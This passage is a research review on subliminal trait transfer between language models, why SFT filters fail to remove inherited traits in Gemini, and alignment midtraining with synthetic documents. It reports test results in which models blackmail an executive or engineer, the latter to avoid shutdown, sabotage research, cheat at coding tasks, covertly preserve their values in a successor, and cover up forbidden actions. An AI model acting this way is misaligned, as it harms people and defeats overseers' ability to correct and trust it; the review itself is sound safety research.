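This predicts weak transfer between models. Adding a cat vector makes a model talk about cats, which other models could recognise, but it also changes which numbers the model chooses in ways that depend on its weights. Filtering the data down to numbers leaves just the second effect. A copy of the same model can reproduce that effect by learning the cat vector, but the numbers carry no useful signal for a different model. Qwen2.5-7B students named the cat 68% of the time after training on a Qwen2.5-7B teacher's numbers, up from 2% before. The same numbers changed the rate by at most 4 percentage points in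 Qwen2.5 models of other sizes, and usually by less than 1.

A single vector doesn't explain the whole effect. Adding the teacher vector at one position made the teacher's numbers easier for the original model to predict, but only about a third as much as the full system prompt did. The explanation also fails for the digit network. A student that could adjust only its biases, the closest equivalent of learning a steering vector, read digits no better than chance.

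A fixed vector also does not easily explain the wolf-loving students described earlier, which mentioned wolves constantly under one system prompt and almost never under another. A fixed vector should have an effect under both, so those students must have learned to produce the shift only in certain contexts.

### Prompted and steered teachers

Hadley and Gultepe found more directly conflicting results when they gave some Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B teachers a system prompt and others a steering vector. Students of steered teachers learned a close copy of the vector at the layer where the researchers had applied it. Students of prompted teachers had about as strong a preference for the animal but did not learn such a copy. The researchers then froze the weights and trained a single vector directly on the numbers. This worked even better than ordinary fine-tuning for steered teachers but failed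 for prompted ones.

The two teams measured different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. Hadley and Gultepe built their vectors from requests like "Tell me about cats", which may capture thinking about cats rather than loving them, while the other team compared a cat-loving prompt with a neutral one. This difference can't explain why Hadley and Gultepe also failed when they trained a vector from scratch. However, they allowed that vector to act at only one layer, and some of the other team's successful tests applied one at every layer. For now, the claim that a vector carries the trait is well supported for steered teachers and plausible but disputed for prompted ones.

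### Whether the numbers mean anything

Two studies suggest that a model's preference doesn't pass to another model through learned associations, such as a cat-loving model writing more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Cloud and colleagues found no such hints in the data, though the hints could have been too faint to detect. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If learned associations carried the preference, the noise should have disrupted them and weakened transfer, but transfer grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama.

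Hadley and Gultepe conclude that subliminal learning is "non-semantic". They think accidental connections in the weights turn a preference into a slight change in the numbers, and a student with the same connections can recover the preference from those numbers. This is consistent with the importance of a shared base model. But noise may also have made the models easier to retrain in general, and they tried only one version of the experiment, on eight animals. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't prove noise is the main cause in a normal model.

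### Weak correlations in ordinary data

If only accidental connections mattered, a trait should never pass easily between unrelated models. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, describe a case where it does. Their explanation, the log-linear account, ignores a model's inner workings and starts from an approximation:

log P(response | prompt, system prompt) ≈ φ(system prompt) · ψ(prompt, response).

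Here φ turns a system prompt into a vector, ψ does the same for a prompt and its response, and the dot is an inner product. Each vector has roughly 10,000 dimensions, far fewer than the number of possible texts. Under this approximation, a system prompt such as "You love owls" makes each possible response, even one unrelated to owls, a little more or less likely, depending on whether the response's vector points along the owl direction or against it.

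When an owl-loving teacher writes the data, the responses lean towards owls on average. This holds without the approximation because the average change in log-probability over the teacher's own responses is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Each example contributes little, but as examples are added, the total lean grows faster than the random variation. If the average lean is 0.03 and individual examples vary around it by about 1, then 100 examples give a total of 3 with random variation of about 10, so the lean is too small to detect. With 10,000 examples, the total is 300 and the random variation is about 100.

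The same reasoning suggests that a teacher doesn't need to write the training data. Aden-Ali and colleagues took an existing preference data set and scored each pair of responses by how much the trait prompt increased a model's preference for the chosen response over the rejected one. They kept the highest-scoring pairs and trained a student on them without the trait prompt. In one example, the student began answering in Spanish even though the data contained no Spanish. The method also worked for an animal preference and an evil ruler persona.

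Unlike number sequences, the selected pairs affect unrelated models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports training five students on pairs selected for flattery or misalignment. Four of the students were unrelated to the model that scored the pairs.

Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, set out the account's explanation for this, which assumes that ψ is roughly the same in every model and that fine-tuning changes it very little. But if ψ were the same across models for all text, lists of numbers should also carry preferences easily between models, and they usually don't. The most likely explanation is that ψ is similar across models for ordinary prose, which they all learned from similar sources, but differs for arbitrary strings of digits. The approximation alone doesn't predict which kinds of text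 ψ will differ on.

### Related traits rise together

Most experiments measure only the teacher's trait, so they can miss a preference that ends up somewhere nearby. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers a favourite among 30 colours, cities or animals, and trained students on their outputs, which in most experiments were two-digit numbers. They then measured how much each of the 30 possible answers had gained:

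gain = average of log(probability after training / probability before training),

where the average runs over ten ways of asking for a favourite. A student of an emerald-loving teacher gained more for "green" than for "emerald". In all 30 combinations of model, data and type of trait that the researchers analysed, related answers rose together more than unrelated ones did. This included students trained on solutions to mathematics problems and on Python code.

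Across 900 comparisons, the teacher's favourite answer gained the most 25% of the time, compared with about 3% expected by chance among 30 candidates. In the other 75%, another answer gained more, sometimes by a wide margin. In one case, the teacher's favourite was vermilion, and its student became about 54,000 times as likely as a control student to answer "red" but only 1.2 times as likely to answer "vermilion". Testing that student only for vermilion would have revealed almost nothing. During training, the probabilities of four shades of red first rose together, then red and scarlet rose above the others.

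Zhao and Zhong also used the full pattern of gains to compare the competing explanations. They steered the original model with each teacher's vector and checked whether the same answers rose. Across 12 settings, the gains from steering correlated with actual transfer at 0.35 to 0.81. The similarity between two teachers' changes in number frequencies correlated almost as strongly, at 0.28 to 0.72, while measures based on entangled tokens correlated at only −0.13 to 0.44. This favours vectors over entangled tokens, but the evidence is only correlational because the researchers didn't intervene on either.

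The non-semantic view doesn't easily explain these clusters. Hadley and Gultepe argue that the teacher behaves like a random network, so prompts about lions and tigers needn't produce similar numbers. Zhao and Zhong found that related traits often produce similar numbers. Both can be right if the connection between traits and numbers is arbitrary but smooth. A random linear map, for example, gives its inputs meaningless new coordinates but roughly preserves the distances between them. With a connection like this, lions and tigers would have similar effects on the numbers, even though the numbers themselves have nothing to do with big cats.

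### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Several of these accounts are compatible because they describe different parts of the process. Divergence tokens locate the signal in the data, and steering vectors describe what the student learns from it. The theorem gives a reason for the student to move in the right direction. It can even cover a steered teacher whose weights never changed, because adding a fixed vector at one layer is the same as changing that layer's biases. The inner-product argument applies if the vector is small and the student can adjust the same biases. Entangled tokens look least promising as a general explanation, although they may contribute to the transfer of some animal preferences.

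The dispute over prompted teachers should be the easiest to settle. Researchers could take one model and one set of numbers, calculate the vectors both ways, and train new vectors at one layer and at all layers. If vectors trained at all layers still fail to reproduce the preference, steering vectors can't be the main explanation for that model.

Testing the non-semantic view requires adding *different* noise to the teacher and the student, which Hadley and Gultepe suggest but haven't tried. If accidental connections carry the trait, transfer should weaken as the teacher and student diverge in their connections. If transfer grows as much as it does with shared noise, the noise is probably just making the student easier to train.

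The key question for the log-linear account is how far the agreement between models extends. Researchers could take a Qwen teacher's number lists, keep those that a cat-loving prompt also makes more likely in Llama, and train Llama on them. If the trait transferred, it would mean that the models share some structure even in how they process digits. If it didn't, that would suggest the agreement is limited to meaningful text, in which case filters and paraphrasing should affect number lists and meaningful text differently.

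## Traits that survive filtering when one model trains the next

When a developer finds an unwanted trait in a new model, deleting the fine-tuning responses that show it and retraining often does little to remove it. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated the reasons in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, using three traits of Gemini models. The team calls these traits hereditary because they reappear in a model trained on the outputs of an earlier model that had them.

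The team focused on SFT because of its earlier result in Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, which compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions given only SFT on Gemini's usual data after pretraining. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly on tests of refusals, ethical dilemmas and cheating at programming tasks. Most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour therefore seems to come from pretraining and SFT, not from reinforcement learning. This may not hold for other companies' models, and one reader objected that Google's reinforcement learning might do little for safety.

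The researchers measured each trait with a language model as an automated rater:

- For negative emotion, they repeatedly told the model that it was wrong. The rater scored the intensity of emotion in its replies from 0 to 10, and the measure is the average.
- For doubt about the date, they asked for summaries of documents dated 2026, using 800 prompts. The measure is the percentage of responses that express scepticism, in the reasoning or the answer, that it really is 2026.
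- For blackmail, they adapted a contrived test in which an AI agent handling a company's email comes across an executive's affair. The measure is the percentage of runs in which the model resorts to blackmail.

### Swapping the teacher

After SFT, Gemini 3 Flash shows all three traits and Olmo 3, an open model, does not. The models differ in their base model, their SFT prompts and the responses to those prompts. Post-training diffing is a method of swapping these one at a time to identify which difference produces a trait.

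The researchers drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and built four training sets with different responses to the same prompts. One set used Olmo's original responses, which came from the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote new responses for one of the other sets, with one response per prompt. The researchers trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on each set and measured the traits again. A trait that appears with all four sets must come from the base model or the prompts, while one that appears with Gemini's responses but not with Olmo's comes from the responses.

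How much the student model doubted the date and blackmailed depended on its teacher. Both traits persisted when Gemini 3 Flash learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, but not when it learned from Olmo's. With Kimi and GLM as teachers, the student's scores also tended to be high or low where the teacher's were. However, students doubted the date less than their teachers did and blackmailed more.

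Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's, and changing the teacher had little further effect. The base model also mattered, because Gemini 3 Flash ended up with significantly more negative emotion than Olmo did after training on Olmo's data.

Olmo's low blackmail score is weak evidence, because the model almost never noticed the opportunity and may not be capable enough. Gemini 3 Flash trained on Olmo's responses is a better comparison. It noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other versions, but was the least likely to use it when it did.

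### Why replacement works when deletion fails

The researchers next mixed Gemini's and Olmo's responses at random. Doubt about the date rose roughly in proportion to Gemini's share of the data. Blackmail emerged with fewer Gemini responses and varied more between runs.

They then looked for small groups of prompts that mattered more than the rest, mostly guessing which groups to try. An automated rater selected prompts where either model's response mentioned a date (734 prompts), included roleplay (540), contained a refusal (210) or suggested that the situation might be a simulation (2,327). A fifth group contained 89 refused prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety data set.

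Date mentions turned out to matter for date doubt, and roleplay for blackmail. The pattern was the same for both:

| Responses to the selected prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Appears |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Disappears |
| None, prompts dropped | Gemini's | Remains |
| None, prompts dropped | Olmo's | Stays absent |

Replacing 5% to 7% of the responses removed the trait, while deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. Because the trait survives without any of Gemini's responses to those prompts, Google DeepMind goes too far in calling these groups of examples necessary as well as sufficient. Removing the trait requires giving the student examples of a different response in the relevant situation.

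A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a learner can acquire one of two habits, doubting the date or accepting it. Gemini's responses to the 9,266 other prompts favour doubt by 8 to 1, and its responses to the 734 date prompts multiply those odds by 50, giving 400 to 1. Deleting the date prompts leaves odds of 8 to 1, so the probability that the learner acquires the habit of doubt is still 89%. If Olmo's responses to the date prompts favour acceptance by 50 to 1, replacing Gemini's with them changes the odds to 8 to 50, and the probability of doubt falls to 14%. If Olmo's responses to the other prompts favour acceptance by 8 to 1, adding Gemini's date responses gives odds of 50 to 8 in favour of doubt, or a probability of 86%.

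Deleting examples tests only whether a trait can survive without them. When many parts of the data encourage the same trait, each part can look harmless because the others are enough to produce it. The usual methods of training data attribution, which estimate how much each example contributed to a behaviour, have the same weakness if they work by simulating the removal of a few examples. Google DeepMind compares its approach of swapping responses to activation patching, which inserts activations from a different prompt into a network instead of setting them to zero. Swapping also keeps the prompts and the amount of data constant, so the student can't change just because its training set is smaller. But a swap adds new behaviour, so it doesn't predict what a filter would achieve.

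The date result is more convincing than the blackmail result. None of the other four groups changed date doubt more than expected, whereas almost every group changed blackmail. Even the 89 WildGuardMix prompts, less than 1% of the data, increased blackmail when Gemini's responses replaced Olmo's. The researchers think Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with fictional scenarios, which is plausible in such a contrived test. But they made only one training run for each combination, and blackmail was the noisier measure. Automated raters both chose the prompts and scored the results. The team tested only one student model and presents the work as an informal research update.

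### Mild examples, pretraining and prompts

The simplest explanation for why deletion failed is that a filter catches only obvious examples. Gemini might express slight suspicion in many responses that don't mention a date, and the student could generalise from these. Doubt about dates rose steadily as Gemini's share of the data grew, which fits this explanation but would also fit any other cause spread across the data.

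*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a case that can't easily be explained by mild examples that slipped past the filter. The researchers trained student models on responses from teacher models with planted quirks, then tested whether the students would confess to the same quirks. Removing every response flagged as demonstrating a quirk did not significantly change how often the students confessed. One teacher became drastically more cheerful as a conversation went on. Its students described this quirk in detail, although they were trained on single-turn conversations, which could not show it.

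Pretraining alone can't explain Gemini's date doubt or blackmail, since the same base model lost both traits after training on Olmo's responses. The choice of prompts can't explain them either, because the prompts never changed. Either factor could still explain negative emotion. Olmo's prompts may contain few situations like being told repeatedly that an answer is wrong, in which case the training data don't show the model how to react and it falls back on its prior. Some of Gemini's own prompts may also draw out frustrated responses. The researchers did not test which was responsible.

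Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found stronger signs that earlier training had an effect. They fine-tuned a pre-SFT version of Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples, then scored each example for its likely contribution to seven habits, such as presenting both sides of an argument or telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the highest-scoring 10% or 25% was rarely better than removing the same number at random. The clear exception was refusing harmful requests. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often.

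Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the same habits. Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already learned them before SFT, as parts of an assistant character, and that almost any chat data could bring out that character. When they stripped bold formatting from the training data, the retrained model still used bold in as many answers as before.

The filters did work on a trait with a separate source. A model trained on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that a language-model judge scored highest cut this to zero, while random removal cut it to 13.9%. The negative results for ordinary habits are less certain, because the short training run produced a rather poor assistant. Only 49% of its answers counted as usable, compared with 98% for the published Olmo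 model.

### The persona selection model

Rosser and Lee's idea of an assistant character has a more general form. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional heroes and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of these, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give this response to this prompt. Training makes the Assistant more like that character. In Bayesian terms,

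P(character | data) ∝ P(character) × product of P(response | prompt, character),

where the product runs over all the training examples.

This explanatory model accounts for some otherwise puzzling results. For example, training a language model to write insecure code when users haven't asked for it can lead it to express a wish to harm people. The training data contain no such wish, but a person who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. If the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the same code no longer suggests malice, and the broader misalignment doesn't appear. As further evidence, Marks and colleagues cite work on GPT-4o that found a "toxic persona" feature, an internal pattern that controls this kind of misalignment. The feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

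On this account, deleting Gemini's date responses fails because the student can still infer what kind of assistant wrote the rest. An assistant that reasons like Gemini may also doubt the date, even if none of the remaining responses do. Replacing the date responses would work because the new responses are direct evidence of how the Assistant behaves in that situation.

The evidence weakens one version of this idea, in which SFT teaches the student that it is Gemini and the student then acts on what it learned about Gemini in pretraining. The three traits responded differently to changes of teacher and prompts, so a single "Gemini-ness" is unlikely to control them all. Another version, in which the student infers a character from the SFT responses themselves, is still possible but hard to distinguish from generalisation based on mild examples. Google DeepMind does not claim to have distinguished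 the two.

Marks and colleagues cite Gemini's distress over difficult coding tasks as a trait that probably comes from human-like characters in pretraining. This fits the finding that negative emotion depended on the base model and hardly at all on the teacher. They are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account covers. The account can also be hard to refute, because they attribute mistakes that no plausible character would make, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to the network's limited ability to portray the character.

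### Whether different starting weights rule out subliminal learning

Google DeepMind also argues that its results count against subliminal learning, because the teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the student, Gemini 3 Flash, had different starting weights. This was a good argument in June 2026, since the original experiments had suggested that subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share a base model, but later findings have weakened it.

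Tang and colleagues found that preferences can pass between models with different starting weights, but usually very faintly. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama student on a million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The student named the cat in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000, while a Qwen student trained on the same lists did so in 57% to 80%. The Gemini experiment used only 10,000 prompts. When Nief and colleagues trained all of a model's weights on that many number lists, they found no transfer even between identical models. Such a weak effect is unlikely to explain why a student blackmails more often than its teacher.

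Ordinary prose is a more serious problem for the argument. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks of harm to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid them. Both copies answered science and mathematics questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers to questions that every version of the teacher could solve. The data contained no harmful requests or refusals. The researchers then trained students with different base models on these answers and tested them on scenarios where an agent must choose between its goal and someone's safety.

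The students moved towards their teachers' dispositions. A Qwen2.5-7B student avoided harm in 59% of scenarios after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and in 31% after learning from the harm-accepting one. For a student based on IBM's Granite 4.1 8B, the figures were 52% and 28%. The effect was weaker when the teachers were based on a Mistral model, and the Granite students barely differed with those teachers.

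*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can erode a model's safety training even when the data are harmless, so a drop in safety alone doesn't prove that a trait came from the teacher. Tang and Yen controlled for this by training other students on answers from the unmodified Qwen3-32B. For all three student models, the version taught by the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm significantly less often than the version taught by the unmodified one.

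Part of the signal lay in divergence tokens, where the two teachers' choices differed. They made up about 2% of the answers and were often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather", which no safety filter would flag. When Tang and Yen excluded them from training, the gap between the two Granite students fell from 23.5 to 9.5 percentage points, and the gap between the Qwen students fell from 27.7 to 19.6. The effect remained when another model paraphrased the answers. Later preference training for safety made the students more cautious, but the harm-accepting teacher's students were still less cautious than the unmodified teacher's.

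Gemini and the student started from different weights, so the transfer of Gemini's traits is unlikely to depend mainly on a close match between their weights. The traits could still transfer through harmless-looking prose. Gemini's responses to the date prompts were enough to produce date doubt in a student that otherwise learned from Olmo's responses, so much of the signal for that trait probably lies in their statements about dates. Subliminal transfer is a better explanation for the date doubt that remains after those prompts are removed.

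### The same traits in open models

An independent researcher then repeated the study with open models and added censorship as a trait. The teachers answered 20,000 of Olmo's prompts, and the students came from different model families.

In the negative emotion experiment, Gemma 3 27B, a model unusually prone to expressing negative emotion, taught the base version of Qwen3.5 9B. An automated rater removed the 1,011 responses with any detectable negative emotion, but the student still averaged 0.68 out of 10 for negative emotion when repeatedly told it was wrong. A stricter filter that removed 1,988 responses lowered the average only to 0.63. A similar student taught by Llama 3.1 70B scored lower than both averages. The inherited trait was much milder than in the teacher, and most of the increase came from scores of 1 or 2.

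The teacher clearly mattered here but made little difference to negative emotion in Gemini 3 Flash. Gemma may express more negative emotion than the teachers in Google's study, or Gemini's pretraining may already supply most of what a teacher could add.

This experiment also tested whether the student was gloomy because it had learned to identify itself as Gemma. The researcher removed every response that mentioned Gemma, Google or a related name, and retrained. The new student no longer identified itself as Gemma, but it was just as gloomy.

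For blackmail, the teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every run. The trait did not pass to the Qwen base model, but it did pass to Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a much larger model already trained for chat. For censorship, Qwen3.5 9B taught Llama 3.2 3B, and the measure was how often the student denied documented facts on topics that the Chinese government censors:

| Condition | Blackmail | Facts denied |
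|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 4.7% | about 1% |
| Trained on all the teacher's responses | 25.8% | over 30% |
| Relevant examples deleted | 26.2% | about 35% |
| Another model's answers to relevant prompts | 8.7% | about 5% |

The blackmail figures closely match the pattern in Gemini. Deleting the 844 roleplay prompts made no difference, but replacing the teacher's responses to them with answers from a model that rarely blackmails removed most of the increase in blackmail. In the censorship experiment, there was almost nothing to delete, because a classifier flagged only 4 of the 20,000 responses as sensitive. The researcher instead added 660 new prompts about China with answers from a more honest model. When the censoring teacher answered the same prompts, the student denied 48% of the facts.

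Supplying better answers worked for both traits, but a developer has to know which prompts need them. For censorship, the relevant topics are easy to guess, but someone trying to stop an email agent from blackmailing an executive might never think to check the model's roleplay data.

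## Installing dispositions with model-written documents

Replacing a teacher's answers works only if the developer knows which prompts matter. A developer can instead describe the character a model should have and hope the model applies the description in situations nobody listed. In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), the developer does this by having a language model write articles, stories and reports about how an AI behaves and why, then training another model on them with ordinary next-token prediction. SDF is usually called midtraining when it comes between general pretraining and the chat stages.

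A model can use written principles to write training documents, as well as to grade responses as in Constitutional AI. These documents need not contain any conversation between a user and an assistant. The trained model has to connect what it learns from them about AI systems with its own role as one. According to Anthropic's persona selection model, the documents make the trained model more likely to portray the Assistant as a well-behaved character.

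### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) tested whether such text shapes a model trained from scratch. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, added 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and varied only the material about AI.

To measure the effect, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on AI safety texts. Each question describes a scenario and offers an aligned action and a misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, that would serve many different goals. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either follow the developers' specification or secretly preserve its own values in the successor.

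For the 2,671 questions based on articles, six other models wrote documents about an AI facing a similar choice. Each question had about 2,800 documents in which the AI chooses well and about 2,800 in which it chooses badly, for a total of 14.9 million. The documents were research papers, news reports, lectures, science fiction and film plots, and they explained why the AI rejected the other option. The remaining 1,503 questions, based on textbooks, had no matching documents.

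The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any chat training. In the last two rows, the synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training tokens.

| Material about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus misaligned documents | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus aligned documents | 9% | 6% |

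As with Gemini's doubts about the date, adding good examples worked better than deleting bad ones. The textbook results also show that the model had not just memorised the right answers to particular questions. But the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same two-option format and on similar themes, so the textbook questions are not very different from the documents.

Tice and colleagues then post-trained all four models in the same way, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 pairs of responses. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one whose training had included the aligned documents. Unexpectedly, the model whose training had included the misaligned documents also chose misaligned actions less often after post-training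 than the model trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

The documents also worked when added only in the last 1% of base-model training. After post-training, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout. Adding them late took about a tenth as much synthetic text, and a developer could try it without repeating pretraining. The method lowered average scores on ability benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points. Each training run was too expensive to repeat with different random seeds, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

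### How far the effect reaches

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, applied the late version to a stronger model. The researchers started with three copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, another on 230,000 of the misaligned ones, and the third on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it couldn't mask or reinforce the effect of the documents.

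| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues' two-option questions | Aligned documents did best and misaligned documents worst, with smaller gaps than in the original study |
| Seven chat tests | Aligned and misaligned documents led to similar scores on five, and each did better on one |
| Tests of agents, including impossible coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat | No significant difference between the three versions on average |

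Documents about aligned AIs helped more than documents about misaligned AIs on only one chat test, which was for blackmail. The model trained on documents about misaligned AIs behaved better on a benchmark of concern for people's long-term well-being. On every chat test, both models did at least as well as the model trained without these documents.

This counts against the idea that a model imitates the AIs it reads about, since the misaligned documents should have done harm if it did. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document make alignment failures more salient to the model, which may help it learn good behaviour from reinforcement learning. The odd result after post-training in Tice and colleagues' experiment also fits this explanation. A study can't rule it out by comparing good documents with no documents alone.

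OpenAI's experiment is preliminary. It tested one kind of document, with about 340 million tokens for each version, and more text or earlier training might have had a larger effect. Reading about AI safety could also make a model better at recognising when it is being tested, in which case higher scores would exaggerate the improvement. Still, OpenAI's experiment is the better guide to how these particular documents would affect a reasoning model, since Tice and colleagues did no reinforcement learning.

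### Giving reasons as well as examples

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had more success with different texts. They investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. At the time, nearly all of Anthropic's safety training consisted of chats without tools. The researchers concluded that when the model acted as an agent, it reverted to its pretraining prior, which included science fiction about dangerous AIs. As evidence, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude.

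Their first remedy was to train the model on scenarios much like the tests, using only responses in which the assistant behaved well. It had little effect. They then added an instruction to the system prompt that encouraged the model to discuss its values while it wrote the responses, and removed the instruction before training. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

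| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The assistant behaved well in all of the data, so the difference between 15% and 3% must come from how it explained itself. The last row is more impressive because its data is so unlike the tests. In that data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice in a chat.

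To write this advice, Claude drafted and improved a user's question, answered it, and then rewrote the answer with the relevant part of its constitution at hand. Without the final rewrite, misbehaviour was 19%, so that step accounts for most of the benefit. *Claude's Constitution* sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. According to the document, several Claude models contributed to it, so Claude models helped shape the principles as well as writing the questions, answers and revisions.

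Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In some experiments, they added about 12,000 stories in which an AI sets healthy boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations. These cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. They don't know whether the psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

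It's hard to say why Anthropic's documents had a wider effect than OpenAI's. They described a whole character and its reasons, while Tice and colleagues' described single decisions. But the companies' models also differed in their base models and later training. The obvious test is to train two copies of the same base model, one on each set of documents, and then give both the same later training.

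### Knowing a trait and showing it

In June 2026, Google DeepMind tried a similar combination on Gemini 3 Flash. The team wrote a short list of desirable traits, generated documents saying that Gemini had them, and generated chats in which Gemini displayed them while giving advice. It then tested the model in situations unlike those single-turn chats:

- a long conversation with a user whose delusions escalate;
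- a task with tools, where pressure to perform conflicts with ethics;
- an office email scenario in which someone threatens the AI's goals or autonomy;
- a five-turn conversation with an automated auditor that adapts its questions and increases the pressure.

The chat data instilled the traits robustly, even in these tests. The documents were harder to use. They made Gemini much better at naming the traits when asked, for example, "What are three important values?" than chat data alone did, but the early versions didn't reliably show those traits in conversation. The team spent many weeks without a positive result, and training on documents often damaged the model's abilities. Starting from a pretrained model, instead of one already trained for chat, seemed to help.

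At Anthropic, models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less. This doesn't conflict with Google DeepMind's finding, because the Anthropic models were trained on different amounts of text, and more training could improve recall and behaviour independently. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, so the model had not fully adopted the character it could describe.

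Chat data have their own weakness, because a model can learn an accidental pattern from them along with the intended trait. When Google DeepMind wrote examples of Gemini asking for clarification of vague requests, the model began asking for it constantly, even in response to "What is 1+1?". In another data set, more than a fifth of the responses opened by validating the user's feelings. Removing those responses reduced such openings in the trained model from 26% to 20% of responses but did not change how often it confirmed a user's delusions, which suggests that a style can change without the disposition it seems to express.

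A lost ability can also look like a good disposition. Gemini's synthetic chats contained no tool use, and training on them sometimes made it worse at using tools. A model that can't use a tool may invent a reason not to, and its incompetence can then be scored as a refusal in a test of misconduct. Mixing in ordinary SFT data reduced this problem.

### Whether training changes a prior or a surface habit

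Anthropic's researchers differ in how optimistic they sound. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In an example from *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the blackmail tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios.

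The two accounts agree that narrow training can produce a narrow result, but they differ over how much the better methods help. By May 2026, Anthropic had applied those methods to every production model since Opus 4.5 and observed improvements. But Lindsey describes recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Other parts of training, such as rewards that encourage cheating, may have caused these incidents, and Kutasov and colleagues never claimed their methods would prevent that. Lindsey's assessment is still the safer default for a trait that nobody has tested outside its training data.

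A score on one test can't show how firmly a trait is established. Return to the kind of learner in the flattery example, and suppose that two models each misbehave in 9% of cases. One has the prior Beta(0.9, 9.1), worth 10 examples, and the other has Beta(90, 910), worth 1,000. After both see ten examples of misbehaviour, their expected rates are

10.9/20 ≈ 55% and 100/1,010 ≈ 10%.

The two models were indistinguishable beforehand, but the first had little more than a habit. Real networks don't update this neatly, but the example shows why a test of how deep a disposition goes has to include further training as well as unfamiliar situations.

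The advice data did well on unfamiliar situations, while Tice and colleagues' documents did poorly on them in OpenAI's reasoning model. The evidence on whether such effects survive later training is more mixed. After Tidmarsh (2026) trained a model on 3,000 documents about compassion for animals, it scored 77% on a 26-question test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for instruction-tuning. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction-tuning examples. The effects of Tice and colleagues' documents survived training on millions of conversations, but they used far more documents, so the quantity of text may matter a great deal.

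At Anthropic, the benefits of constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning, and the models continued to improve. But the researchers chose training environments that target harmlessness, which the documents also encourage. Commercial models also undergo long training for mathematics, code and agentic tasks, where the reward may be unrelated to character or may even undermine it. OpenAI's experiment is closer to this kind of training.

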